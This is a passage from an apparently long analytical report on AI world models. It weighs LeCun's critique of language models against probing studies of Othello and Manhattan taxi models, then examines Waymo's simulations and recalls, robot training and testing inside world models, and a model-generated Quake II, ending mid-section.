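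Step 4 is the least controversial. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that picking up a coffee mug involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup (ABC News, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026). A controller with no knowledge of these will probably drop the mug.

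### From missing data to a missing model

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. People who live in the physical world write the text, so learning about that world can help a system predict it. Suppose an LLM has to finish the sentence "She pushed both cups equally hard, and the one that slid further was the". It could memorize an answer, but if the training text contains thousands of similar sentences about sledges, shopping carts and suitcases, learning that heavier things are harder to move may be an easier way to get them all right. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces such knowledge.

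LeCun's calculation doesn't show whether language models lack an understanding of the physical world, because counting bytes doesn't measure what someone could infer from them. Newton's laws of motion fit on a postcard, for example, but a reader can infer a great deal from them. And if the child's advantage were only the quantity of visual data, V-JEPA 2, the Meta model that predicts hidden parts of a video, should be well ahead of the child. It learned from more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as the four-year-old has been awake. Yet it can plan a few short movements of a robot arm, which is far less than a four-year-old can do.

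A child also picks things up, drops them and feels their weight. Lee and Keyserling write, "No system is being systematically punished for dropping a glass." They add that training on video encourages systems to learn how scenes look rather than how they feel. This is a good objection to LLMs, but it applies equally to any world model that learns only by watching.

As further evidence, LeCun says there are no domestic robots, no cars that can drive themselves everywhere and no machines that can match a house cat. The world-model companies haven't built a machine that can match one either. These failures show that something is missing, but it may not be an understanding of the physical world. A robot could also fail because its hands are clumsy, its computer is slow or its makers have too few recordings of people doing housework.

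LeCun's view is consistent with LLMs' success at mathematics. He told Gamble that LLMs do well at mathematics and coding because manipulating symbols is most of the reasoning in those subjects. The proofs of autumn 2026 fit that explanation, so they are weak evidence about whether LLMs understand physical objects such as cups.

### Reading a board inside a language model

Researchers can test step 3 directly by looking for a model of the world inside a network. *Emergent World Representations* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2022) did this with the board game Othello. The researchers trained a small language model on 20 million random games, each written as a list of moves such as "C5, D6, E3", and the model had to predict a legal next move. It was not shown a board or told the rules, but only 0.01 percent of its top predictions were illegal, compared with 93 percent for an untrained copy.

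The model hadn't simply memorized the games. Li and colleagues trained a new model without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02 percent.

They then looked for the board in the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes its input. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from the activations after each move whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe got about 1.7 percent of squares wrong. On an untrained model, the error never fell below about 25 percent, so the probe was not computing the board by itself.

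But a model could represent the board without using that representation to predict moves. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the model's activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed color, then checked which moves the model predicted as legal. It averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it missed. It would have averaged 2.68 if the change had not affected its predictions. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

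Later experiments strengthened the finding. Li and colleagues had needed a fairly complicated probe, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a weighted sum of the activations is enough if the probe classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, rather than by whether they are black. A simpler probe is less likely to be working out the board itself instead of reading it from the model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99 percent accuracy.

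There is related evidence from models trained on ordinary text. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) describes an experiment that ran place names through Llama-2 models and saved the activations at the end of each name. The experimenters then looked for a set of weights W that would turn the activations A into the places' real coordinates Y, by minimizing

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the error in the coordinates. The second penalizes large weights, to keep the formula from fitting chance patterns in the data. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites the finding that Llama-2 represents geography and calendar time in this simple form as evidence that LLMs build world models from text.

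A map of cities is only part of a world model, though, because it represents a state and not the result of an action. A model trained on Othello moves is closer to the strict definition, because its "words" are actions and it has to update the board after each one. Ordinary writing describes actions less completely, and rarely records, for example, how hard someone pushed a cup.

### The taxi that lost its place

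Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argued that tests like these can make a model look better than it is. In a hypothetical version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the grid is full. A program could have no information about the board, always treat every column as available, and still propose a legal move more than 99 percent of the time.

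"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" describes models trained on routes through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in the paper's data. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, and the models were trained to predict the next turn. One model was trained on the shortest routes, another on slightly altered shortest routes, and a third on routes that wandered at random. Nearly all of the turns they predicted were legal.

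Vafa and colleagues then tested whether a model treats two routes to the same corner as leading to the same place. If the model had a real map, the ways onward it considered possible from that corner would not depend on how the taxi got there. They also forced the taxi to take random detours. The table combines their results with a later measurement of how many intersections a researcher can reliably identify from the model's activations.

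| Training routes | Score for treating the same place alike (out of 1) | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% of turns | Intersections readable inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 12.7% |
| Altered shortest | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 99.6% |

The model trained on the shortest routes could find its way across Manhattan, but not after a street closed. Even the third model failed on about a quarter of routes when three in four turns were random detours. The map that Vafa and colleagues drew from its routes included impossible streets and flyovers, and they concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the real map.

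The last column comes from *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), which examined the third model's internals and concluded instead that the model had an accurate map but sometimes lost track of its position on the map.

In one experiment, researchers inserted the code for an intersection into the model, gave it a turn, and checked which intersection's code grew most. This is close to a direct test of the transition rule, P(s′ | s, a). Out of about 4,500 possible intersections, the correct next one ranked first for 76.6 percent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 percent. In another experiment, they changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection one move from its destination. The model then chose the correct final move in 93 percent of 200 cases, while without the change it did so in none of them.

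The model made these mistakes because it stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns in its activations. Training routes were usually short, so on a long trip far from the destination, the signal for the current corner weakened and the signal for another corner could overpower it. The taxi then made a turn that was legal only at the other corner. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct signal, the success rate in their detour test rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. More than a quarter of the trips still failed, so better tracking of the taxi's position would not have fixed everything.

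It matters a great deal for the premise whether the model has a bad map or has a good map but doesn't know where the taxi is, even though a passenger would notice little difference. A missing map might require a new kind of system, but a map that the model uses badly may only require different training. The table also suggests that different training may be enough. All three models learned by predicting the next turn, yet only the one trained on random routes acquired a good map. A model trained only on sensible routes gets little practice at predicting what happens after a wrong turn.

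Changing the training task can help too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also trains the model to predict its own next latent representation, an idea close to LeCun's JEPA but applied to a language-model design. Beckmann and colleagues found that this raised the share of streets they could read out of a smaller taxi model from 81.9 to 94.8 percent. The model's success with detours barely changed, rising from 77.5 to 78.5 percent.

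Full-sized LLMs also have knowledge that they fail to apply. In Vafa and colleagues' tests, GPT-4, already an old model in 2024, solved all of a set of simple seating puzzles but scored only 0.21 out of 1 on recognizing that different clues could allow the same arrangements. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) describes cases in which a model represents a small world described in its prompt but doesn't use that representation for later predictions. A few worked examples can get it to do so.

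### Tests with pictures and video

In November 2025, Li wrote that the best multimodal models rarely did better than chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, or at mentally rotating objects. She added that they couldn't navigate mazes or predict basic physics.

VSI-Bench, an earlier test from December 2024 that Li helped to write, asks more than 5,000 questions about videos of real rooms, such as which of two objects is nearer to the door. People averaged 79 percent on a sample of the questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model tested, got 45 percent, and a program that always gave the most common answer would have got 34 percent.

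These figures are too old to describe the models now on sale. Such evidence goes out of date quickly. Scores on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, for example, rose sharply within six months of the benchmark's release. Those games are abstract, so the rise doesn't prove that the models can judge distances in a room, but it does make Li's list of failures a poor basis for a forecast made a year later. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues, including Li, still thought that most multimodal systems could not track a coherent environment over time.

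Question-and-answer tests can also miss whether a model predicts physical outcomes precisely enough to act on. A model could correctly answer that a full cup will slide less far than an empty one and still be unable to predict whether a particular push will move the cup 3 cm or 4 cm, which a robot working near the edge of a table needs to know. Zhang and colleagues say that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use, so better scores on these tests would not be enough to judge world models either.

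### Language models inside robots

The contrast between LLMs and world models also assumes that they are separate products, but leading LLMs now train on images and video as well as text. LeCun argues that the method is still wrong. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he describes cutting video into small squares, turning these into word-like tokens and training a large model to predict the next few frames, and says, "Frankly, it doesn't work that well". But the first Genie also turned video frames into tokens and learned to predict them, and it generated worlds that responded to a player, so the approach, whatever its faults, can produce a kind of world model.

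Robots blur the line further. Many now use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which puts a pretrained vision-language model in charge of a machine's movements. A typical VLA works in a loop:

1. A vision encoder divides the camera image into patches and turns each one into a list of numbers in the form that the language model uses for words.
2. The instruction, such as "move the cup away from the edge", enters as ordinary text.
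3. The language model processes the image and the instruction together.
4. It outputs a movement. Some VLAs write this as a string of tokens, while others pass their activations to a smaller network that generates a short stretch of smooth motion.
5. The robot moves, takes a new picture and starts again.

To build one, developers take a model already trained on text and images and train it further on recordings of robots, often with people operating them by remote control. This training adjusts the model to reproduce the operator's movements.

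Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, represented movements as tokens by dividing the range of each kind of movement into 256 steps. If a gripper could move 10 cm in one direction, each step would be about 0.4 mm. Tokens are therefore precise enough to push a cup, and the hard part is choosing the right one.

Pretraining on language and images gives the robot knowledge that its own recordings don't contain. A person can ask RT-2 to pick up the extinct animal, and it will choose a toy dinosaur, though no operator ever demonstrated that request. In unfamiliar situations RT-2 succeeded 62 percent of the time, against 32 percent for DeepMind's earlier controller, which lacked this pretraining. (RT-2 was also far larger, so pretraining may not deserve all the credit.)

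Language helps much less with the movement itself. Yilun Du of Harvard says that "Language contains little direct information about how the physical world behaves". *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* (John, 2026) describes an alternative from Du's team, which learns from internet video and generates a short clip of how the robot should perform a task before it moves. Video doesn't reveal an object's weight very well either, and Du acknowledges that accounting for weight remains a challenge. He also acknowledges that many of the team's tasks take place in fairly static surroundings.

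Gamble identifies two limits on VLAs. They learn from recordings of remote-controlled robots, which are slow to collect because each hour of recording takes a robot and a skilled operator. What a VLA learns on one robot's body also transfers poorly to another. A world model could help with both, because it can be trained on video of any hand or machine to predict how a cup falls. But a robot still has to connect those predictions to its own motors, and even V-JEPA 2 needed some robot recordings to do that.

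A VLA is a policy, so it doesn't meet the strict definition of a world model. Newer designs are beginning to combine policies and world models. Zhang and colleagues describe "world-action models" that learn to generate images, predict changes and control a robot in a single network. It would be hard to say whether such a system had replaced the VLA or was a better VLA.

### Which claim the forecast needs

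People who say that LLMs don't understand the physical world may be making any of three claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

It is false as a general statement that LLMs have no world model, since language models have built working representations of Othello and Manhattan from lists of moves. LeCun told an audience at Brown University on 1 April 2026 that almost no AI agents could predict the outcome of their actions (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra was writing programs that predicted the results of its moves in ARC-AGI-3 games. It is less clear whether LLMs have anything comparable for everyday physics. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) notes that researchers who look inside these models have rarely studied spatial reasoning.

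**LLMs have a world model that is too imprecise or unreliable for control.** This is the most plausible of the three. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes LLMs as "often reactive rather than truly predictive", and the taxi experiments show that a good map can still produce bad driving. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) points out that the relevant knowledge in an LLM-based agent is also scattered across the prompt, the model, its tools and the code that runs it, which makes errors hard to find and correct. But most of the evidence comes from small worlds or older models, and none of it measures how accurately a current LLM can predict the result of a push.

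**LLMs could acquire a good enough world model from other data.** LeCun thinks this is a dead end. The random taxi routes suggest that the right data can make a very large difference, and VLAs show that developers can build on a language model instead of starting again. Nobody has yet shown that the result will be precise enough for general housework. Getting the data may be the harder part. Zhang and colleagues call recordings of actions and their results the scarcest input in the field, and a company can't collect them from the web as it collects text.

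Morgan Stanley's argument depends only on the second claim. Jonas's team said that LLMs have trouble keeping a consistent picture of an environment, which could be true even if they have a rough one. If that weakness lasts, companies will have a reason to pay for something better.

The third claim matters more to investors. If LLM developers can fix the weakness by adding video and robot data, physical AI could still become an enormous market, but much of the money might go to the companies that already sell LLMs. Google sells both LLMs and world models, and it built Genie 4 on one of its Gemini models.

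## World models in self-driving cars and robots

Most of the money in the forecast depends on the third premise, that world models can represent an environment well enough to be useful in cars and robots. How good a model has to be depends on how a company uses it.

A world model can generate training data for a controller. A few bad examples among thousands may do little harm, and engineers can still test the finished controller on a real machine.

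Engineers can also use a world model in place of a real road or kitchen to test a controller before release. The model has to simulate failures accurately, because a robot that drops cups could pass the test if cups never fall in the simulation.

Planning while the machine is acting is the most demanding use of a world model, because a wrong prediction leads directly to a wrong movement and a slow one delays the machine.

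### Waymo's simulated roads

Waymo trains and tests its driving software in simulations generated by its world model. Its cars have cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, which contains no lidar data, so Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data too. The resulting model, which Waymo (2026) introduced in February, generates what the cameras and lidar would detect as the car drives through a scene.

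Engineers can control a scene by changing how the car drives, rearranging the roads, traffic lights and other road users, or describing what they want in words. They can begin with a recording of a real drive and switch partway through to generated images to stage an encounter with a car going the wrong way. They can also turn a dashcam video from Norway into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed there. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

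A recording of a drive only covers the route the car took. Engineers can rebuild the scene from Gaussian splats, as Marble does, but the image degrades if the simulated car strays far from that route, because no camera recorded those views. Waymo's model generates plausible versions of the missing views, so engineers can ask whether a car that gave way could safely have gone first.

A plausible simulation may still be wrong, and simulations of the rarest events are the hardest to check. Waymo's cars have driven in plenty of rain, so engineers can compare generated rain with real rain. They presumably have no lidar recordings from inside a tornado. Waymo calls its simulations highly realistic, but the announcement gives no measurement of how closely the generated lidar matches real lidar.

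Longer scenes, such as two drivers working out who goes first in a narrow lane, are also harder to compute and keep stable. Waymo has a more efficient version of the model, which it says simulates these scenes with far less computing.

### What billions of virtual miles show

According to Wallstreetcn, Waymo drove billions of virtual miles with the model based on Genie 3. But Waymo itself described its driving software as "navigating billions of miles in virtual worlds" and then introduced the new model, without saying how many of those miles the model had produced. Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) treated those miles as already driven and said the new model would add more. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) put the figure at tens of billions by August, though its wording could refer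 to a total or to a single week.

A rough calculation suggests that the world model produced only a small part of the 10 billion simulated miles. At 30 miles an hour, that distance takes about 333 million hours. The start-up Odyssey's model keeps one chip busy for each user. If generating the images also kept one chip busy throughout each drive, the job would occupy 38,000 chips for a year. Simulations that need less computing would be enough for most ordinary driving.

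Simulated miles are a poor measure of safety, however Waymo produced them. Suppose simulated cars wrongly enter one in every 1,000 closed lanes they meet. At that rate, the real fleet would make this mistake about every two days if it met 500 closed lanes a day, but about every 200 days if it met five a day. Engineers choose what to simulate, so they can't learn from the simulation how often real cars will meet a closed lane. The error rate also depends on how realistic the simulated cones and signs are. If they are easier to see than real ones, running the simulation a million more times will make the estimate more precise but won't correct it.

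Virtual miles are much better for finding faults. If a simulated car drives into a flood, engineers can look for the cause and fix it, even if floods are far too common in the simulation. Waymo has a separate AI system, the Critic, that looks for bad driving in simulation and on the road. Without it, the company writes, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". The Critic can judge how the car drove, but good driving in a simulation doesn't show that the simulated world is accurate.

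Waymo's cars have had trouble with closed lanes for much of 2026. In June the company recalled its cars after they drove into closed highway construction zones in 13 incidents (Popa, 2026, *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

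The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo stopped driving on freeways everywhere and recalled all 4,488 of its cars, but still had no final fix at the end of November. It issued a separate recall of the same cars because they didn't stay stopped when police signalled by hand. In August, Waymo had used an officer's hand signals as an example of what vision-language models help its cars understand.

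Floods are a similar case. In February, Waymo's simulated scenes included a submerged cul-de-sac. In May, Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars because some could not avoid standing water, according to DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo cars stalled on flooded streets in San Francisco that day, even though the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance.

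So a company can generate a convincing simulation of a flood long before its cars can cope with a real one. But DoNews points out that the failures don't prove the world model was inaccurate. A car may enter a closed lane because it doesn't recognize the signs, or because it does but prioritizes avoiding something else. A perfect simulator could reveal both faults, but engineers would still have to fix them.

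Real driving is better evidence of safety. Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and by August they had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. The crash figure, which Rivers quotes, is the company's own, but it is based on real driving. The closed-lane incidents in the autumn don't contradict the crash figure, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in them.

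### Traffic that reacts

The unsolved problems Jonas's team listed include several road users acting at once, which happens in most driving. When engineers replay a recorded drive, the other traffic doesn't react to the simulated car. If the car brakes, the one behind it keeps to its recorded path. Waymo therefore relies on closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding vehicles respond to what the car does.

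Those responses have to be right, because a car that learns from simulated drivers who always give way will learn to push in, and one that learns from drivers who never do will wait far too long at junctions. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly. Four road users who can each speed up, slow down or carry on have 81 combined responses at one moment and 6,561 over two. Road users also affect each other, so a cyclist who swerves may make the driver behind brake.

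Engineers can avoid the problem by deciding in advance what other road users will do. This works for testing whether the car could survive someone cutting across three lanes, but not for Waymo's question of whether a cautious car could have gone first, because that depends on how the other driver would have reacted. Waymo says its simulated traffic reacts naturally, but it doesn't say how it checks this.

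One of the November incidents shows how hard this can be. California Highway Patrol cars were deliberately holding back traffic on Highway 280, and a Waymo tried to get past them. Each patrol car on its own might have looked like a slow vehicle with room to overtake, but together they formed a roadblock. A simulator that simulates each driver independently would give a car little practice at recognizing a roadblock, however realistically each one drove.

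### Training robots on generated data

Morgan Stanley's team cited research in which robots trained on generated data did about as well as those trained on real interaction. Judging by date and wording, the most likely source is an experiment described the same month in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026).

For each task, Wang and colleagues recorded about 600 short episodes of a two-armed robot handling objects, which took one person around six hours. They trained a world model on the recordings. A person then operated the robot inside the model, for example to pick up a mug that existed only on the screen, and the team saved these sessions as demonstrations.

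The team trained four controllers, each on 100 demonstrations per task. Each controller's demonstrations were all generated, all real or a mixture. The tasks were sweeping a pile of pieces into a tray, putting a mug on a plate, threading a rope through clips, and pushing a T-shaped block into position. The robot did the block-pushing task both in reality and in MuJoCo, a conventional physics simulator. The table gives average scores for three of the controllers.

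| Controller | Trained on generated data only | Trained on real data only |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 (a VLA) | 73.1% | 88.8% |

A robot that grasped the mug but didn't get it onto the plate earned half the points, so these are not strict success rates. The source of the data made little difference for Diffusion Policy and ACT. π0.5 scored almost 16 points lower on generated data, so "about as well" overstates its result.

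The samples were also small. Wang and colleagues ran each controller 100 times in MuJoCo but only 10 times on each real task. If a robot succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 56 to nearly 100 percent. For 7 of 10, the range is 35 to 93 percent. A difference that would matter in a factory could easily go undetected in ten attempts.

At this scale, the method also uses more real data than it saves, since the team recorded 600 real episodes to replace 100 real demonstrations. It becomes worthwhile if a lab makes thousands of demonstrations with the same model. The recordings may also be easier to make than expert demonstrations because the robot only has to play with the objects. *DeltaWorld* (2026) accurately describes the benefit as training several controllers without *additional* real-robot interaction. But a person still has to perform every generated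 demonstration, so the method reduces robot use more than human labor.

Wang and colleagues made progress against drift. Their model stays stable for more than 10 minutes on one consumer graphics card, far longer than Genie 4's sessions. During training, they added a little noise to the earlier frames so that the model learned to handle its own imperfect predictions. Its task is also easier than Genie 4's, because it only generates a small picture of one table and the team restricted some of the robot's movements.

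Morgan Stanley's team expected generated data to supplement real data in the short term, and later results support this. *DexTouch-WM* (2026) compares controllers trained on either 200 real recordings per task or 100 real and 100 generated ones. Over four tasks on a real robot, one controller averaged 0.731 with all-real data and 0.694 with the mixture. The generated recordings still relied on real ones for their opening images and actions, and the world model generated only what the robot would then have seen and felt. The benefit of the generated data varied by controller and task, even when the generated recordings resembled real ones.

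Practice inside a world model can also improve a robot that has already learned from real demonstrations. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), robots started with 200 to 500 real demonstrations of each task, then improved with the help of simulated attempts. Using a new world model, WorldSync, raised success rates on all four tasks, and the final rates were 12 to 24 percentage points higher than with an older model. With 25 attempts per task, that is three to six extra successes, which is encouraging but not very precise.

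In *World-Gymnast* (2026), robots that practised in a world model did better on three of four real-world tasks than robots that practised in a conventional simulator. But conventional simulators remain the most widely deployed in robotics because most learned models aren't yet good enough to be useful, according to the newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5*.

All of this stems from a shortage of action-labelled data. V-JEPA 2 learned to plan from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. According to Xia, in *Would “The Great Parallel” for Embodied AI Come True?*, the company Generalist trained GEN-1 on half a million hours of physical interaction recorded with cheap wearable devices. That is about 8,000 times as many hours. GEN-1 is neither a VLA nor a world model. If real recordings become cheap enough, companies will have less reason to pay for generated ones.

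### How a small error drops a cup

Large amounts of data won't help if the recordings leave out what decides whether a grasp holds. Suppose a robot lifts a paper cup of water between two fingers. The cup has a mass of 0.3 kg, so gravity pulls it down with a force of 0.3 × 9.8 = 2.94 newtons. Each finger presses with a force N, and friction at that finger can support up to μN. The number μ, the coefficient of friction, measures how well the two surfaces grip each other. The cup stays in place if

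2μN ≥ 2.94

The robot's world model has learned that μ is 0.5, so any N of at least 2.94 newtons should hold the cup. The robot squeezes with 3.1 newtons, to be safe. But the cup is slightly damp, so μ is really 0.45. Friction can support only 2 × 0.45 × 3.1 = 2.79 newtons, and the cup starts to slip. Surfaces usually grip less once they are sliding. If μ drops to 0.4, the cup slides almost 7 cm in the next 0.3 seconds.

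An error of that size leaves a robot arm slightly off target when it moves through empty air, but can make it drop a cup it is holding.

The obvious answer is to squeeze harder, and for a china mug it works. A paper cup might buckle at 3.5 newtons. With the real friction, the robot needs at least 3.27 newtons, so it has a safe range of only 0.23 newtons, and the condition of its hand starts to matter:

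- **Worn motor.** If an old motor delivers 6 percent less force than the controller asks for, a planned grip of 3.4 newtons becomes 3.2, and the cup slips.
- **Static friction in a joint.** A stiff finger joint doesn't move until the motor pushes hard enough to free it, and then it jumps, because it takes less force to keep a joint moving than to start it. A jump that adds 0.2 newtons at the fingertip uses up almost the whole safe range.

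If a little more water brought the mass to 0.36 kg, the robot would need to squeeze with 3.92 newtons to hold the cup. That would crush it, so the robot would have to support the cup from below.

A camera can't measure any of this before the cup moves. A person picking up the cup would feel it slip and adjust. Robots can do something similar with touch sensors, and the models in *DexTouch-WM* predict both touch and images. Engineers also train controllers on simulated cups with varying friction so that the controllers learn to leave a safety margin, but that margin can't be wide for a paper cup.

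### Testing robots inside a world model

Testing robots in the real world is slow, partly because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. In a world model, the robot's controller receives generated images and chooses its movements, the model generates the results, and engineers count the successes. They need to know how closely that count matches the robot's success in real tests.

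*RoboWorld* (2026) reports one of the best results. Eight controllers ran inside a learned simulator, and another AI model judged their success. Their scores had a correlation of 0.989 with their scores on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots. (A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of scores lay on a straight line.) The whole evaluation took 100 hours of computing on a single high-end chip.

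*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six controllers over 540 evaluations. The test was easier in one way because the model received each controller's complete sequence of actions. The controllers never had to react to the generated images, so the images couldn't mislead them. An engineer testing a new controller would first have to run it somewhere to get its actions.

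A high correlation can hide serious errors. It doesn't change if every score is 20 points too high, and it is easier to achieve when some controllers are excellent and others terrible. Engineers often want to choose between versions that are nearly as good as each other. *PrimeSim* (2026) gives an example in which the true scores come from a conventional simulator. A video model adapted for robotics had a correlation of 0.91 over eight controllers, but it gave these scores to the best three:

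| True success rate | Success rate in the video model |
|---|---|
| 79% | 67.0% |
| 82% | 69.3% |
| 85% | 66.7% |

The video model ranked the best of the three last. PrimeSim, a newer model, put all eight in the right order and was never off by more than 7 points.

Other world models make robots look better than they are. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made tasks easier than they are in reality, though the comparison used only five real attempts per task for each controller. Wang and colleagues found a slight bias in the same direction on three of their four tasks.

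The errors can be worst for bad controllers. *DreamTrue* (2026), which also used a conventional simulator as its reference, found that older world models showed failed grasps as successes. The line that best fit their results was

predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

A robot that never succeeded would have a predicted success rate of about 9 percent, and one that succeeded 10 percent of the time would have a predicted rate of about 18 percent. For a robot with a true rate of 90 percent, the prediction would be off by just over one point. A likely cause is that robot recordings, like driving video, mostly show things going right. DreamTrue, which its developers trained further on what would have happened with different actions, cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

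All these correlations compare the average scores of different controllers. A company with one controller to release has a different question, which is whether a simulated attempt predicts the result of a real attempt from the same starting position. If ρ is the correlation between individual attempts, the best way of combining n real attempts with unlimited simulated ones is worth

n / (1 − ρ²)

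real attempts. With ρ = 0.9, 20 real attempts are worth about 105. With ρ = 0.3, they are worth only 22. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SureSim, a method that combines real and simulated attempts in this spirit. When the correlation was low, adding simulated attempts did not make its estimates any more precise than real attempts alone.

As with cars, simulation may be most useful for finding faults. *When the World Is the Test Suite* also describes how Google tested its Gemini Robotics controllers in a world model based on the video generator Veo. The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. For the strongest controller, the predictions for different kinds of unfamiliar situation had a correlation of 0.86 with the real results. But when the team searched for dangerous behavior inside the model, it found some and then reproduced it on a real robot.

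### Planning on a real arm

V-JEPA 2 has the best-known results for planning with a world model on real robots. Bessemer Venture Partners, an investor, writes in *Can world models unlock general purpose robotics* that the model picked up and placed objects successfully 80 percent of the time on arms in different labs, with no training for the particular task. Assran and colleagues report in their paper that the rate was 80 percent for a cup and 65 percent for a box.

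Assran and colleagues also compared V-JEPA 2 with Octo, an openly available VLA, which succeeded 15 percent of the time with the cup and 10 percent with the box. The difference is large even though each lab made only ten attempts at each task. But Octo was already an old VLA, and V-JEPA 2 was given pictures of the intermediate stages to aim for, so it did not have to work out that it should grasp the cup before moving it.

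Homes and factories have far more variety than these tests. 上观新闻's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (August 2026) says V-JEPA 2's representations have not been clearly shown to be good enough for planning in open settings. It quotes Randall Balestriero, who has worked on JEPA with LeCun, asking how anyone can know that a representation has kept the information a planner will need. It also reports that Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, considers poor generalization the biggest bottleneck in embodied AI.

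World-action models, which combine prediction with control, are newer rivals to VLAs. The blogger vishruthb, in *on the current state of world models for physical intelligence*, says they cope better with changes in lighting, camera noise and clutter because they have learned from so much varied video, while VLAs cope better with new camera angles and starting positions. World-action models might therefore suit a warehouse, which can fix its cameras in place more easily than it can keep its shelves tidy, and VLAs might suit a robot that walks around a house and sees everything from new angles.

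Neither approach has clearly won on real robots. Xia says the RoboArena scores are still shifting significantly as the two kinds of system compete. Even a clear win for world-action models wouldn't show whether predicting the future helps a robot choose its movements, because learning from video might also improve a controller that acts without predicting. To find out, a lab would have to train two controllers on the same video and let only one of them use its predictions when it acts.

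## World models in games and digital content

Morgan Stanley's team expected world models to spread first in digital content, because mistakes there do little harm. But mistakes matter more in a game on sale than in a designer's sketch. Players pay for the game, spend weeks getting good at it, and expect to resume where they left off.

### What a game engine stores

A conventional game runs on an engine, a program that keeps an exact record of the game's state, such as where every object is, how much health the player has and what is in their bag. Many times a second, the engine reads the player's input, applies the rules, updates the record and draws a picture from it. If a player with 75 health takes 10 damage, the engine stores 65 and displays the new number on the screen. As Popular AI (2026) points out in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, the engine doesn't have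 to make up whether a locked door is still locked after the player walks away.

A playable world model such as Genie predicts the next frame from earlier frames and the player's input. It handles a health counter that reads "75" as a shape in the image, and after the player is hit, it draws whatever shape its training makes most likely. That may well be "65", but no part of the system has subtracted 10 from 75. A locked door that goes off screen stays locked only if the model can still use the frames that showed it.

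*Game Worlds on Tap*, an article about Genie 2, explains that Genie acts as both graphics engine and physics engine. If Genie worked well enough, it would replace a studio's existing engine, whereas a Marble scene would go into that engine.

### Quake II inside a model

Jonas's team used Microsoft's playable *Quake II* as an example of a game without an engine. The model that generates it belongs to Muse, Microsoft's family of world models for games. An earlier Muse model learned from seven years of recorded play of the game *Bleeding Edge* and generated about one frame a second, according to Microsoft Research's *WHAMM! Real-time world modelling of interactive environments*. The *Quake II* model needed only one week of play, recorded by professional game testers on part of a single level. It generated a little over 10 frames a second at 640 by 360 pixels. Tom's Hardware's *You can now play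 a real-time AI-rendered Quake II in your browser* put the public demo's frame rate in the low to mid-teens.

The *Quake II* version is faster because it predicts all of a picture's tokens at once, whereas the earlier model produced 540 tokens per picture one at a time. A network with about 500 million parameters first predicts all 576 tokens from the last nine frames and the player's actions. A smaller network then refines the picture by repeatedly hiding some of the predicted tokens and predicting them again.

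Microsoft's researchers could walk, jump, shoot, blow up barrels and find the level's secret areas. They also described what went wrong:

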